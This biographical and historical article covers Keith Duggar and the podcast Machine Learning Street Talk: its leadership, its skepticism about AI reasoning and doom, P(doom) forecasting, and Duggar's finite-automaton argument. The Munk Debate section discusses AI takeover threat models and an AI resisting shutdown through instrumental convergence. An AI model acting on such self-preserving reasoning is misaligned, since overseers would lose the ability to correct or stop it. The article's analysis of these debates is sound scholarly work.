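# Keith Duggar and the skepticism of Machine Learning Street Talk

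## The show, its hosts and who runs it, 2020 to 2022

Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST) is a London podcast and YouTube channel that publishes long technical interviews about artificial intelligence. Tim Scarfe runs it, and Keith Duggar is a regular co-interviewer. The show has a reputation for skepticism both of AI hype, meaning claims about AI capabilities that go beyond the evidence, and of warnings of AI doom, meaning the extinction or permanent disempowerment of humanity by advanced AI. Duggar argues on the show as well as asking questions, and may have shaped that outlook. But a co-interviewer can be prominent on screen without choosing the guests or deciding what stays in the edit, so any claim about his influence needs separate evidence. The label of doom skeptic also fits him badly in at least one respect, since the critic who debated him on the subject in 2024 described his estimate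 of the danger as high.

Doubting the hype about AI is consistent with having a high P(doom), the field's term for a person's estimate of the probability of AI doom. AI doom is one kind of existential risk, which is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. A high P(doom) is mostly a view about machines that do not yet exist, whereas doubts about hype concern existing machines, in MLST's case above all language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude. One contributor to *Philosophers On GPT-3 (updated with replies by GPT-3)* explained that a language model is a very large neural network that learns from text to predict the next word. Someone may think that such a system only imitates reasoning and also that a later system, built differently, could kill everyone. Someone else may be deeply impressed by present models and expect no catastrophe from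 their successors. Doubt about present models justifies doubt about future danger only with a further premise, for instance that nothing much better is coming for a very long time, and that premise needs its own argument.

### How an episode is made

MLST makes its programs for engineers and research scientists, according to YesPress' *Machine Learning Street Talk* (2026), a company profile from October 2026. The YouTube channel had about 220,000 subscribers at the time. The interviews are free, and MLST is funded by sponsors and paying members. Scarfe describes the editorial approach as "We don't dumb things down." The work goes into preparing for the recordings and editing them.

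Machine Learning Street Talk publishes a good deal of supporting material with its episodes. When Yi Ma, a deep learning researcher at Hong Kong University, came on in December 2025, the show released the 99-minute conversation with eighteen titled chapters, an interactive transcript, Ma's slides and a timestamped list of the books mentioned. One chapter is titled "LLMs: Memorization Masquerading as Understanding." The thesis is Ma's, but someone at the show chose it as a heading, and choices like this account for much of the show's tone.

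The editor had even more room in the early episodes, because a recorded introduction often ran before the interview. In the show's published chapter lists, Scarfe's introduction takes up the first fifteen minutes of a February 2021 episode with J. Mark Bishop, a professor who argues that computers will never understand anything. His introduction to an episode with the physicist Bob Coecke that May takes up the first thirteen. Duggar also recorded introductions, though shorter ones, and a January 2021 episode on Bayesian statistics opens with five minutes of what the hosts titled Duggar's philosophical ramblings.

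### From three founders to one

Scarfe started Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST) with two other YouTubers, Connor Shorten and Yannic Kilcher. MLST announced the new channel in its notes to the first episode, dated April 24, 2020, and listed Duggar as one of four special guests. The episode was about POET, an algorithm that invents learning problems and their solutions together, so that it reaches a hard task through a series of easier ones.

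Scarfe and Duggar, who would become the show's regular pair, both had doctorates. Scarfe's is in machine learning, and at the time he also had a YouTube channel called Machine Learning Dojo. Duggar's is from MIT, which the show still mentions in its description. Duggar's early contributions tended to be about theory. They included the episode on Bayesian methods and one in September 2020 on the theory of computation, the mathematical study of what different kinds of machine can and cannot calculate.

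Duggar's name does not appear in the notes for some months after the first episode. During that time the three founders reacted to conference keynotes by the deep learning pioneers Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, and interviewed researchers about their new papers. Shorten's name stops appearing after June 24, 2020. Duggar's returns on September 7, in an episode about that summer's dispute over exam grades in Britain. Scarfe took part in all 21 episodes in the audio feed from that date to the end of the year. Duggar took part in 14, which made him a host in practice.

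MLST's descriptions of itself followed, with some delay. In an undated early description, MLST named Kilcher, Scarfe and Duggar as the channel's managers. Shorten isn't mentioned, so the description probably dates from the second half of 2020 or later. By the middle of 2022, the wording was "MLST is run by Dr. Tim Scarfe and Dr. Keith Duggar," with "regular appearances" from Kilcher. The top episode on that copy of the page is from June 16, 2022, which dates the wording fairly closely.

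The credit then changed again. It now named Scarfe alone as running the show, left out Kilcher, and used the phrase about regular appearances for Duggar. The change came after mid-June 2022 and most likely by the summer of 2023, since this version appears above a Machine Learning Street Talk episode list that begins with a commentary on the Munk Debate on AI, a public debate held in June 2023. Vaidyanathan (2023), in *Machine Learning Street Talk appearance*, a notice that a University of Waterloo neuroscience lab posted in April 2023, offers slight support for this dating. It called MLST a podcast by Scarfe and didn't mention Duggar, though a guest's lab might well name only the host it had dealt with. Machine Learning Street Talk has kept the new wording since and was still using it in September 2026. The show's profile on X uses the word "cameos."

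It is reasonably clear that Scarfe has had editorial control from 2023 on. MLST itself says he runs the show, which for a show of this sort means booking the guests, editing the recordings and deciding when to release them. Company information also supports this. YesPress reports that the company behind the show, a British limited company bearing MLST's name, dates from May 2024 and has Scarfe as director.

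It is less clear who ran the show in the earlier period, because the 2022 description gives Duggar an equal share. Some evidence suggests that Scarfe was already in charge. A January 2021 episode with Kenneth Stanley, then a researcher at OpenAI, has a chapter on "why he runs MLST," where "he" refers to Scarfe, and some of the show notes are written in the first person as Scarfe. But Duggar sometimes worked without him. In September 2021, Duggar and Connor Leahy, the founder of the open research group EleutherAI, interviewed Jeff Hawkins, who has a theory of how the brain models the world. Most likely, Duggar and Scarfe shared the interviewing in these years while Scarfe did most of the producing, but a credit line and some chapter titles cannot prove this or show who wanted a particular guest.

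### The stated policy

The rewritten descriptions also show that opposition to hype became part of the show's image only later. At first the show was described as offering exciting discussions of "the latest and greatest" in machine learning, a phrase that any technology channel might use. By June 2022 the hosts said they "believe strongly in diversity of thought in AI" and covered the main ideas of the field while "avoiding hype where possible." In the next version, which is still current, the commitment is to "intellectual diversity" and the show covers the field "with the hype surgically removed." A modest aim had become a claim of success. If the slogan reflects the show's stance, that stance hardened at about the time Duggar's billing shrank and Scarfe became the only person named as running the show.

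None of these versions mentions doom, existential risk or safety, so doubting warnings of catastrophe was never part of MLST's published policy. In February 2022, the hosts wrote in their introduction to an interview with the computer scientist Pedro Domingos that they had decided to stop discussing politics because it was divisive. Domingos had been on the show a year earlier to talk about cancel culture.

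The guest list suggests that the hosts took diversity of thought seriously. Tom Zahavy of DeepMind came on in March 2021 to argue that maximizing a reward could solve any task. LeCun and Bengio both gave interviews in early 2022. But critics of deep learning came back more often. Between November 2020 and June 2022, the linguist and logician Walid Saba, who thinks that statistical models will never understand language, took part in five episodes, one of them as an interviewer. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has long argued that deep learning needs to be supplemented with symbolic reasoning, took part in three.

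UC Irvine's *Machine Learning ‘Street Talk’ Podcast Features Reality Check* (2022) announced an episode with Sameer Singh and Yasaman Razeghi. Razeghi had found that language models were more accurate on reasoning tasks when the relevant terms appeared more often in the training text. In its notes, Machine Learning Street Talk presented this as proof that large models do well on such tasks only because they memorize the dataset, and added that OpenAI should have done the work itself. A correlation does not establish that memorization is the only reason, so the show oversold a result that supported skepticism about AI.

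### GPT-3 and the question of understanding

GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020, was the first big test of these attitudes, and it allows a rough comparison of the show with and without Duggar. The founders discussed it on June 6, 2020, when Duggar was still only a past guest. The chapters of that episode include "Is GPT-3 reasoning?" and a discussion of "memorization machines." Three months before Duggar became a regular, then, the founders were already raising the skeptical question that people now associate with Duggar. Duggar therefore did not bring the skepticism to the show, but may have added to it.

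Scarfe and Duggar discussed the subject by themselves on September 16. They went through articles by Marcus and Saba against deep learning, then spent about nine minutes on whether neural networks can reason at all, and finished with ARC, François Chollet's test of abstract reasoning. An episode of November 8, with Kilcher and Leahy, has a chapter called "GPT-3, we have changed our minds." The title doesn't show how their view changed, but they seem to have begun taking GPT-3 more seriously. The next chapter is about whether writing prompts is a new form of software development, and in notes from the same week the hosts wrote of the model's "incredible power" to pick up a task from a few examples.

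The show's fullest treatment of GPT-3 came on November 28, 2020, after the hosts had got access to the model and experimented with it. The video ran nearly four hours, and Machine Learning Talk's *We Got Access To GPT-3!* lists its chapters. It opens with a teaser and an introduction by Scarfe, followed by about 36 minutes of trials in which GPT-3 has to sort numbers in Python, crack a substitution cipher, complete letter-string analogies and act as a database. Interviews with Marcus, Leahy and Saba follow. Duggar's part comes late and lasts about 21 minutes. It starts with the observation that people use machine learning for jobs they cannot write code to do, then turns to what pattern recognition and understanding are.

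The trials involve running the model and examining its output. Duggar's segments start with what the words mean and what sort of task machine learning is for, which a viewer would need to know to tell what the trials had shown. The New Savanna blogger, in *What's up with GPT-3, neural nets, and machine learning?* (2020), found the video long and rambling but useful, with opinion for, against and in between, and recommended the discussion in which Scarfe and Duggar try to separate pattern matching from reasoning, crediting both of them. The same topic came up in the interviews: Leahy's has chapters on why GPT-3 cannot reason and whether it understood, and Saba's has one on understanding and pattern recognition. Other participants in the program were already asking the question, but Duggar posed it more sharply than a demonstration could. Saba, Scarfe and Kilcher gave the closing statements.

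Guests argued both sides of AI doom in the same weeks. On November 1, 2020, Scarfe, Kilcher and Alex Stenlake, a frequent panelist, interviewed Leahy about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. Leahy believed that AI "will go wrong by default" and that nobody knew what to do about it. On December 20 the guest was Eray Özkural, an AI researcher from Turkey, who accused Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Max Tegmark, three of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, of "doomsday fear-mongering" that captured research money. Duggar missed Leahy's interview but joined him a week later for the November 8 episode, which also had alignment on its agenda, so his place on Özkural's panel doesn't by itself suggest a preference. The Özkural episode has chapters called "Doomsaying to Control" and "Fear the Basilisk!", but these may well be the guest's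 own phrases, so they are poor evidence of what either host believed.

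## Existential risk on the show, 2023 to August 2024

Guests on Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST) had been arguing about existential risk since 2020, and it became a public subject in March 2023, when an open letter called for a six-month pause in the development of advanced AI. MLST responded on April 1 with a 27-minute episode. The episode notes put the number of signatories above 1,500 and listed global competition among the problems with a pause. The next day the show released "Avoiding AGI Apocalypse," a much longer interview with Connor Leahy, who by then ran the alignment company Conjecture. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can do most of what people can do. Scarfe had recorded the interview in December 2022 without Duggar.

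### Robert Miles, with both hosts

Duggar joined Scarfe to interview Robert Miles, who explains AI safety to a general audience on YouTube. The episode was released on May 21, 2023, under the title "There is a good chance this kills everyone," presumably Miles's words. Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*, later introduced Miles as the most popular person explaining AI safety to a general audience. On that occasion, Miles said that the people who run the AI companies see a double-digit chance of driving humanity extinct and carry on regardless.

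Going by the chapter list in Machine Learning Street Talk's *ROBERT MILES* (2023), the two-hour conversation began with nearly 14 minutes on alignment. Miles and the hosts then discussed the physical limits on what any AI could do, the speed of progress and the arms race between developers. They spent another 14 minutes or so on whether AI systems would fight humans or cooperate with them. Much of the case for danger depends on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. They spent only about two minutes on it and the question of whether an AI would protect its goals from being changed.

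Some of the episode's material was skeptical. The only paper in its references is Rylan Schaeffer's *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, which attributes many apparent leaps in ability to the way researchers score the tests. The episode also devoted three minutes near the end to criticism of the communities that work on existential risk and alignment.

The notes list both hosts as the panel but don't attribute any question to either of them, so the episode is weak evidence about Duggar in particular. The questions in the chapters on physical limits and utility theory may have been his, since he often took the theoretical topics in 2020, but that is a guess. The hosts didn't publish a verdict. They praised Miles's "extraordinary contributions" and put the most alarming sentence available at the top of the page. This shows that they were willing to feature the warning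 prominently, but not that they believed it, since an alarming title also attracts viewers.

### The Munk Debate, without Duggar

Six weeks later the show did publish a verdict, in an episode without Duggar. Scarfe and David Foster, who wrote a textbook on generative AI, spent just over two hours on the Munk Debate over whether AI research and development poses an existential threat. Max Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio argued that it does, against Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who writes on the limits of AI.

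Scarfe and Foster found the case for a threat largely speculative. According to Machine Learning Street Talk's published summary, they strongly disagreed with Tegmark's claim that AI has a "blast radius" large enough to cause extinction, because he did not credibly explain how that would happen. They faulted Bengio for supposing, without evidence, that machines would come to want to preserve themselves. They also criticized LeCun, who argued the other side, for being too general and not explaining why nobody should fear superintelligence in the near future. They strongly agreed only with Mitchell's view that scenarios of malevolent or misguided superintelligence are speculation unsupported by today's AI.

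The complaint about Tegmark is the important one, and Scarfe had already heard a reply to it. In the interview released that April, Leahy described what the notes call "futuristic whack-a-mole." A futurist proposes a way AGI could do harm, someone else proposes a fix for that scenario, and the exchange begins again. As Machine Learning Street Talk summarized it, Leahy argued that there may be many more scenarios than either person can think of, especially when the system is smarter than both. On this view, anyone who demands the exact mechanism is asking people to predict the moves of something that plans better than they do. A chess beginner can likewise be confident of losing to a grandmaster without knowing how it will happen.

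The chess example supports Tegmark's argument less than it seems to, because the beginner's confidence rests on a long record of strong players beating weak ones, in a game where the two sides plainly want opposite things. Nobody has such a record for superintelligent machines. To apply the argument to AI, Tegmark would need to show that AI systems far more capable than people are coming, that their goals would conflict with ours, and that their intelligence would give them power over the physical world. There can be evidence for or against each claim even if nobody can say how the catastrophe would happen. So the missing mechanism doesn't refute Tegmark, but without one he needs this evidence, and Scarfe and Foster were entitled to ask for it.

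Their treatment of Bengio is weaker. A machine can resist being switched off simply because it has a goal that it cannot achieve once it is off, even if it has no humanlike desire to survive. Nearly any goal meets this condition. This is a case of instrumental convergence, the claim that very different goals lead to the same intermediate aims. One can doubt that future systems will pursue goals so determinedly, but the lack of emotions in present systems is irrelevant to this argument, though the summary mentions emotions among the things general AI still needs.

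Scarfe and Foster also shifted the question when they concluded that no speaker had made a credible case that "today's AI" poses an existential threat. The motion was about research and development, and so about where the work is leading. Someone who thought the systems of 2023 harmless could consistently have voted for it. Evidence from present systems bears on the motion only if combined with some view of how fast and in what direction they will change. Scarfe and Foster seem to have recognized this when they asked LeCun for reasons not to fear superintelligence soon, but they did not ask Mitchell for such reasons.

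The summary ends with regret that the debaters discussed possibilities rather than "probabilities grounded in evidence." A year later, the show had a guest who denied that anyone could supply such probabilities.

### Sayash Kapoor and whether P(doom) should guide policy

Sayash Kapoor, then a doctoral candidate in computer science at Princeton, studies the effects of AI on society. On July 26, 2024, he and his professor Arvind Narayanan published an essay on estimates of extinction risk, and by August 5 MLST had released an interview with Kapoor that covered it. Extinction risk takes up 12 minutes near the start of the episode, *Sayash Kapoor*, and the rest is mostly about AI agents and how to test them. The episode notes don't name the interviewer. They open with the essay's first sentences, and the chapters on risk follow the essay's order. This suggests that Kapoor mostly explained his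 case rather than defending it under questioning, though chapter titles can't show how hard anyone pressed him.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) consider three ways a forecaster might justify a probability to a skeptic. One is induction from similar past events, as when an insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Extinction by AI has no such reference class. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but neither is much evidence of whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Another is deduction from a trusted model. This works fairly well for asteroids, because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. There is no comparable model of technological progress and governance.

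That leaves subjective judgment, and those estimates vary widely. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 3 percent, and the middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25 to 12 percent. Among people with a proven record in forecasting, the median was 0.38 percent. The participants spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds.

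The most original part of the essay explains why trusting whoever has the best record doesn't settle the matter. Suppose that one forecaster always gives the true probability of an event, and that another does the same but never goes below 1 percent. The second forecaster exaggerates every remote danger, perhaps by a factor of thousands. Yet if true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only about one event in a hundred, and on those events the difference in score is tiny. With a floor of ε, the average gap is of order ε² under the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Random variation in the average score shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts, so telling the two apart takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ forecasts. For ε = 0.01, that is a hundred million. Under the Brier score, which uses the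 squared distance between forecast and outcome, the figure is 1/ε⁶, or a trillion. A forecaster with a fine record on elections may therefore still give extinction a 1 percent chance when the right figure is one in a million.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict AI development based on such numbers. They prefer policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and they want forecasters to predict nearer milestones, such as effects on the labor market.

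Shapira, who would debate Duggar later that year, went through the MLST interview point by point on his own podcast. In *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??*, Shapira (2024) called the essay "a simple misunderstanding of the basics of Bayesian epistemology." For a Bayesian, a probability is a degree of belief, which can apply to a unique event and be revised as evidence comes in. A frequentist ties probability to how often something happens over many similar cases. Shapira's objection would be decisive if Kapoor were demanding frequencies before anyone may use a number, since no one could then assign odds to any unprecedented event.

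But Kapoor and Narayanan make a slightly different claim. They say they largely agree with the blogger Scott Alexander, whose defense of probabilities for unique events Shapira recommends to his listeners. They object to using these particular estimates to justify coercion, because in their view a government needs grounds for its restrictions that citizens could not reasonably dispute, and these estimates are too contested for that. This is a view about political legitimacy, which Bayesian epistemology doesn't settle.

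Shapira's side of the dispute has force on a different point. A government acts on a probability whether or not an official writes one down. If a restriction costs one unit and would avert a loss of a thousand, it is worth having when the chance of the loss is above 0.1 percent, so a government that rejects it on cost-benefit grounds is behaving as though the chance were lower. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants the restriction. They may be right, but they also assert that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and one reader reasonably asked under the essay how they could know this if the risks are so uncertain. The question doesn't undermine their more modest recommendation, to prefer policies that make sense across a range of estimates, but their claim that restrictions would probably increase risk depends on the kind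 of estimate they distrust.

Another reader raised a problem with using P(doom) in policy. An estimate of asteroid risk can leave out human efforts to deflect the asteroid, which gives a baseline for judging those efforts. AI has no clean baseline, because companies work on making their systems controllable as part of making a product that sells.

### Who came on

Three episodes are too few to show whether the choice of guests was one-sided. Machine Learning Street Talk's dated list has 54 episodes between January 28, 2023 and June 5, 2024, excluding a second release of one interview. The count below is based on titles and published notes. An episode counts as a warning if any guest warns of existential risk, even with an opponent present, and every episode with Leahy counts as a warning. Episodes where guests known for their views on risk came to talk about something else are counted under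 other subjects.

| Episode type | Episodes | Guests |
|---|---|---|
| A guest warns of existential risk | 6 | Connor Leahy (5), Robert Miles (1) |
| A guest dismisses it, with nobody warning | 1 | David Foster |
| AI's dangers or superintelligence are a subject, but the guest's position is different or unclear | 4 | Carla Cremer and Igor Krawczuk, Luciano Floridi, Daniel Dennett, Jürgen Schmidhuber |
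| Commentary on the proposed pause, no guest named | 1 | None |
| Other subjects | 42 | Various |

The classification of the group of four episodes is doubtful. Cremer and Krawczuk treated AI risk as an old problem of politics and power with known solutions, and the philosopher Dennett worried about machines that pass for people. Floridi and Schmidhuber are in this group because their episode titles give the topic but not their position. Even if all four episodes were counted as dismissive, warnings would still outnumber dismissals six to five.

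However, only two people gave all the warnings. Leahy's five episodes total about ten hours. In three he appeared with another guest: the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach, the programmer George Hotz, and Beff Jezos, a leader of the e/acc movement, which wants AI developed as fast as possible. His last appearance, in April 2024, was bonus material from the day of the Jezos debate. MLST clearly gave the safety case airtime, but it relied heavily on Leahy, a friend of the show since 2020, to make it. This count puts Neel Nanda and Mitchell under other subjects. Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks partly for the sake of safety, had four hours in June 2023, and Mitchell came on that September to criticize AI benchmarks.

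Three interviews from the summer of 2024, after the list ends, lean the other way. One is Kapoor's. In another, in July, Sara Hooker of the AI company Cohere criticized laws that use computing power as a measure of risk. Her episode was part of a series made with Cohere, though Machine Learning Street Talk stated that nobody had told the show what to say. In August, Pedro Domingos returned for an episode titled "AI should NOT be regulated at all!" Scarfe is the only credited interviewer on the Hooker episode, as he is on Dennett's and on Leahy's of April 2023.

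## Duggar's argument that language models cannot fully reason, September to November 2024

In September 2024, Scarfe and Duggar made an episode about o1, a model OpenAI had just released. Before it answers, o1 writes out a long chain of thought, meaning intermediate steps in ordinary text. The episode had no guest, so the opinions in it are the hosts' own, and it is better evidence of Duggar's views than the interviews are.

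According to MLST, the hosts criticized claims about AI reasoning and stressed that people need to oversee AI when they use it. They compared neural networks with Turing machines and discussed what reasoning is, for about eight minutes each. Later they tested o1-preview on a logic puzzle for twenty minutes. They cut about an hour from the conversation and put the full recording on Patreon.

Other early users disagreed about how good o1-preview was. Understanding AI's *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability* reported that it had solved every text-based reasoning puzzle from the writer's earlier articles. The mathematician Terence Tao, whom Willison (2024) quoted that week, compared working with o1 to advising "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student." Tao found that o1 could reach a correct solution with a lot of hints but didn't come up with the key ideas.

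Shapira answered the hosts on September 18. He is a tech entrepreneur who started Doom Debates in mid-2024, and the title of one interview with him puts his P(doom) at 50 percent. He belongs to PauseAI, a volunteer group that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI. The purpose of Doom Debates is to make the public aware of "imminent extinction from AGI" and to improve the quality of debate about it. In many episodes, Shapira plays someone else's recording and comments on it. The one on Scarfe and Duggar lasts just over two hours, and more than twenty minutes of it cover the argument against reasoning in language models.

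A week later Shapira returned to the subject for eleven minutes, under the heading "LLMs: Finite State Automata or Turing Machines?" Duggar then agreed to debate him, and Shapira released the debate on October 8. They spent about fifty minutes arguing about Turing machines and the logic puzzle, and most of the remaining time on AI doom.

### Why a fixed context makes a finite automaton

A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a fixed number of states and no other memory. It reads its input one symbol at a time, and its current state and the new symbol determine its next state. A Turing machine also has a fixed set of rules, plus an unlimited tape. At each step it reads the symbol in front of it, writes a symbol in its place, moves one square left or right, and changes state. Computer scientists generally accept that a Turing machine can carry out any procedure a computer can.

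Duggar used this distinction to explain the limits of current language models, which he considered finite automata. He had good grounds for this classification, which Schuurmans (2023) stated in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* for any deterministic language model that takes in text of limited length.

The reason is that a language model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can process at once. Suppose the window holds 4,096 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the vocabulary has 50,000 of them. The window can then hold a finite number of different full-length texts, about 50,000^4,096, or roughly 1 followed by 19,247 zeros. A deterministic model always continues the same text in the same way, so the text in the window serves as the automaton's state. Text that has dropped out of the window has no further effect. Sampling words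 partly at random doesn't give the model any more states.

Such a machine cannot always determine whether every opening bracket in a text has a matching closing one. Suppose each bracket is one token and the window slides along the text. The brackets match if 5,000 opening ones are followed by 5,000 closing ones, but not if there are 5,001 opening ones. In both cases the window ends up containing nothing but 4,096 closing brackets, so the model must give the same answer and get one case wrong.

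A model that kept notes could avoid this failure, because a running count of 5,000 takes only four digits. But a count is not enough when there are both round and square brackets. The closing brackets have to match the opening ones in reverse order, so the machine must store the whole sequence of brackets still open. A machine with ten bits of memory has 1,024 states, which is enough for the 1,023 sequences from depth 0 to depth 9. Depth 10 adds another 1,024 sequences, so at least two sequences must share a state. The machine then treats both the same way, even though the closing brackets that correctly complete one are wrong for the other. Adding memory only moves the failure to a greater depth. A Turing machine can write each opening bracket on its tape and cross it off when the matching closing bracket arrives, so the same short program works at any depth.

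To extend his argument from brackets to reasoning, Duggar needs a further premise, that reasoning fully means being able to carry out any procedure, however much memory it takes. No finite automaton can do that. But a machine that falls short of this standard could still reason very well about every problem that fits in its memory, so the argument depends heavily on how "fully" is defined.

### Laptops, megabytes and Terence Tao

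An obvious objection is that every physical computer is finite too. A laptop has a fixed amount of memory, so strictly speaking it is a finite automaton, yet nobody concludes that laptops can't compute. The objection is correct about the hardware, but if the owner installs more memory, the same bracket-checking program can handle deeper nesting unchanged. A Turing machine, whose memory can grow as needed, is a good model of that program. Duggar can therefore say that his complaint is about the kind of program a language model has learned. That is a reasonable position, but it turns a mathematical claim into one about training, which counting states cannot settle.

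Shapira and Duggar also discussed for about six minutes whether anyone needs more than a megabyte of context. A megabyte is eight million bits, enough to keep track of round and square brackets nested almost eight million deep, or to store about 170,000 words of English text. If the tasks people care about fit in a megabyte, the limit has no practical effect.

Another chapter of the debate is titled "Is Terence Tao a Turing Machine?" Tao's brain is finite, so without paper he has the same formal limit as the model. He can keep going on paper until it runs out, but a fair comparison then has to give the model some paper too.

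The two then compared people and language models at factoring numbers, a task where it is easy to confuse a shortage of memory with other weaknesses. Factoring a twelve-digit number by trying every possible divisor may take a million divisions, but it needs very little memory, only enough to hold the number, the current divisor and the working for one division. A model that got each division right 99.99 percent of the time would still make about a hundred mistakes. It would fail because it is unreliable, and a larger context window would not help.

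Shapira conceded a point about five minutes into the discussion of Turing machines, just before the question about a megabyte, where Doom Debates lists a chapter called "Liron Concedes on a Point!" The chapter's placement suggests that he accepted the formal classification and went on to argue that it makes little practical difference, though the title alone can't confirm this. Shapira says he debates by looking for a double crux, a disagreement that would change either person's mind about the main issue if it were resolved. The formal classification isn't one for him, since he could concede it and still hold that a large enough finite machine could reason well enough to be dangerous.

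### What training finds and what memory adds

If Duggar's complaint is about what models learn, the best evidence for it is an experiment by Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022). In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, they trained 20,910 networks on 15 tasks, such as reversing a string of letters, and tested them on longer sequences than they had trained on. The Chomsky hierarchy ranks problems by the memory they require. A finite automaton can solve the problems at the lowest level. Problems at the next level, such as checking that two kinds of bracket are correctly paired, need a stack, which is a pile of symbols in which only the top one is accessible. The third level requires a tape of limited length, and the highest requires a Turing machine's unlimited tape.

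Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, failed to generalize on the tasks that a finite automaton cannot solve. They could fit the training examples perfectly, but even large amounts of data and training time did not help them generalize. Only networks with a stack or tape attached managed the tasks that require one. Delétang and Ruoss's team took the best of ten training runs each time, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. The transformers had learned something that worked at the lengths they had seen rather than the general procedure, which is close to the evidence Duggar's argument needed.

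However, none of these networks could read its own output, and they had to answer without writing down intermediate steps, whereas o1 writes many before it answers. A transformer does a fixed amount of processing for each token, so a model that writes more tokens does more processing, and it can use what it has already written. The experiment therefore supports Duggar's argument more strongly for the networks of 2022 than for o1, the model he was discussing.

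Schuurmans had meanwhile shown how much a model gains from external memory. He connected Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google language model, to a simple store of named values. A short program fetches a prompt from the store and passes it to the model, then saves the values in the model's answer and fetches the next prompt. With the right prompts, the system simulates a universal Turing machine, which can run the program of any other Turing machine. The one Schuurmans chose has fifteen states and two symbols. In state A, for example, it leaves the symbol unchanged and moves right, going to state B if the symbol was 0 and staying in A if it was 1. Schuurmans only had to check that the model gave the right output for each of the at most thirty combinations of state and symbol.

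Schuurmans did not retrain the model, and he restricted the surrounding program to operations that a finite automaton could perform. The system's unlimited power therefore comes from attaching memory to a limited controller, as in a Turing machine. So the fact that a language model is a finite automaton is weak evidence about what a system containing one can do. But the model was following a table of rules that a person had written, so the result proves only that it can execute any algorithm in small steps and doesn't show that it could invent one.

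In October 2024, the month of the debate, *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* extended the result to a model without external memory. Earlier work had considered chains of thought of limited length, but the new proof lets the chain grow without limit. It treats the text as a circular queue, in which the model reads from the front and adds to the end, so it eventually reads everything it has written. Such a model can simulate a universal Turing machine even though its context window stays the same size.

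Duggar's argument still holds, but only in a narrower form. The bracket example assumed that text outside the window was permanently lost, and here the model gets it back. A chatbot that must stop at some maximum length or loses its earlier text is still a finite automaton.

### The pillar with four holes

The puzzle the hosts gave o1-preview was about a pillar with four holes. In October, Doom Debates described it as a brain teaser that language models "can't solve yet." It matches a problem that Martin Gardner popularized in 1979 using four glasses on a turntable. In the pillar version, the holes face north, east, south and west, and each hides a switch that is up or down. You can reach into two holes at once, feel the switches and set them as you like. When you take your hands out, the pillar spins unless all four switches match, and afterwards you can't tell which hole is which. You need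 a procedure that is certain to make all four match.

Five moves are enough:

1. Reach into two opposite holes and turn both switches up.
2. Reach into two neighboring holes and turn both up. At least three switches are now up, so if the pillar spins again, exactly one is down.
3. Reach into two opposite holes. If one switch is down, turn it up and you have finished. If both are up, turn one down. The two switches that are down are now neighbors.
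4. Reach into two neighboring holes and flip both switches. If they matched before you flipped them, all four match now. If they didn't, up and down now alternate around the pillar.
5. Reach into two opposite holes and flip both switches. All four match.

Working this out takes some thought but almost no memory. Four switches have sixteen possible settings, but only four unsolved patterns if one ignores rotation. A very small finite automaton could carry out the procedure, because it only requires remembering which move comes next and what one's hands have just felt.

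The puzzle is therefore poor evidence for the argument about Turing machines. A model that fails it has a weakness, perhaps in planning when the puzzle's state is hidden, but the model has far more memory than the task needs. A correct answer from a later model would not prove much either, because the solution to the turntable version has been in print for decades and the model might have learned it.

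### Kambhampati and the charge of retrieval

In July 2024, two months before the o1 episode, Machine Learning Street Talk interviewed Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University. He made a different argument against reasoning in language models, one in which he took the possibility of memorized answers seriously. He held that language models can generate creative ideas but cannot truly reason, and that they are essentially advanced n-gram models. An n-gram model predicts the next word from how often each word followed the previous few in its training text.

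Shapira's reaction to this interview, Doom Debates' *Liron Reacts to Subbarao Kambhampati on Machine Learning Street Talk* (2024), came out on November 28 and lasts about three hours. He spent 26 minutes on the difference between reasoning and approximate retrieval, 28 on problems about stacking blocks, and 17 on the Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet.

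The cipher is a good test of Kambhampati's claim. Someone who has understood the rule can decode a shift of four as easily as a shift of thirteen. A model that relies on retrieval should do much better with thirteen, which is common on the internet. The cipher does not test memory in Duggar's sense, since a tiny automaton can decode any fixed shift. Kambhampati was asking whether models had learned the procedure at all, while Duggar was asking how far they could take a procedure if they had, so a model could pass either test and fail the other.

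Kambhampati's claim is also easier to overturn, because each new model can be better than the last. Shapira's chapter "AIs Becoming More Robust" suggests that they are improving, and Kambhampati himself soon described some progress. He returned on January 23, 2025 to discuss o1 with Scarfe, in an episode that doesn't credit Duggar. Machine Learning Street Talk's *Subbarao Kambhampati* (2025) covers tests of o1's planning and why its better performance takes so much computing power. Kambhampati thought that OpenAI had probably trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding successful reasoning much as DeepMind had rewarded wins when it trained its Go program AlphaGo. His new complaint was much milder than calling the models advanced n-gram models. He described "fractal intelligence," meaning that they are brilliant at some moments and fail unpredictably at others.

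In 2024, the show's doubts about whether language models can reason came from at least two independent sources. Duggar specialized in the argument from the theory of computation, but the audience would have heard the argument about retrieval without him.

### The theorem and the mathematics of 2026

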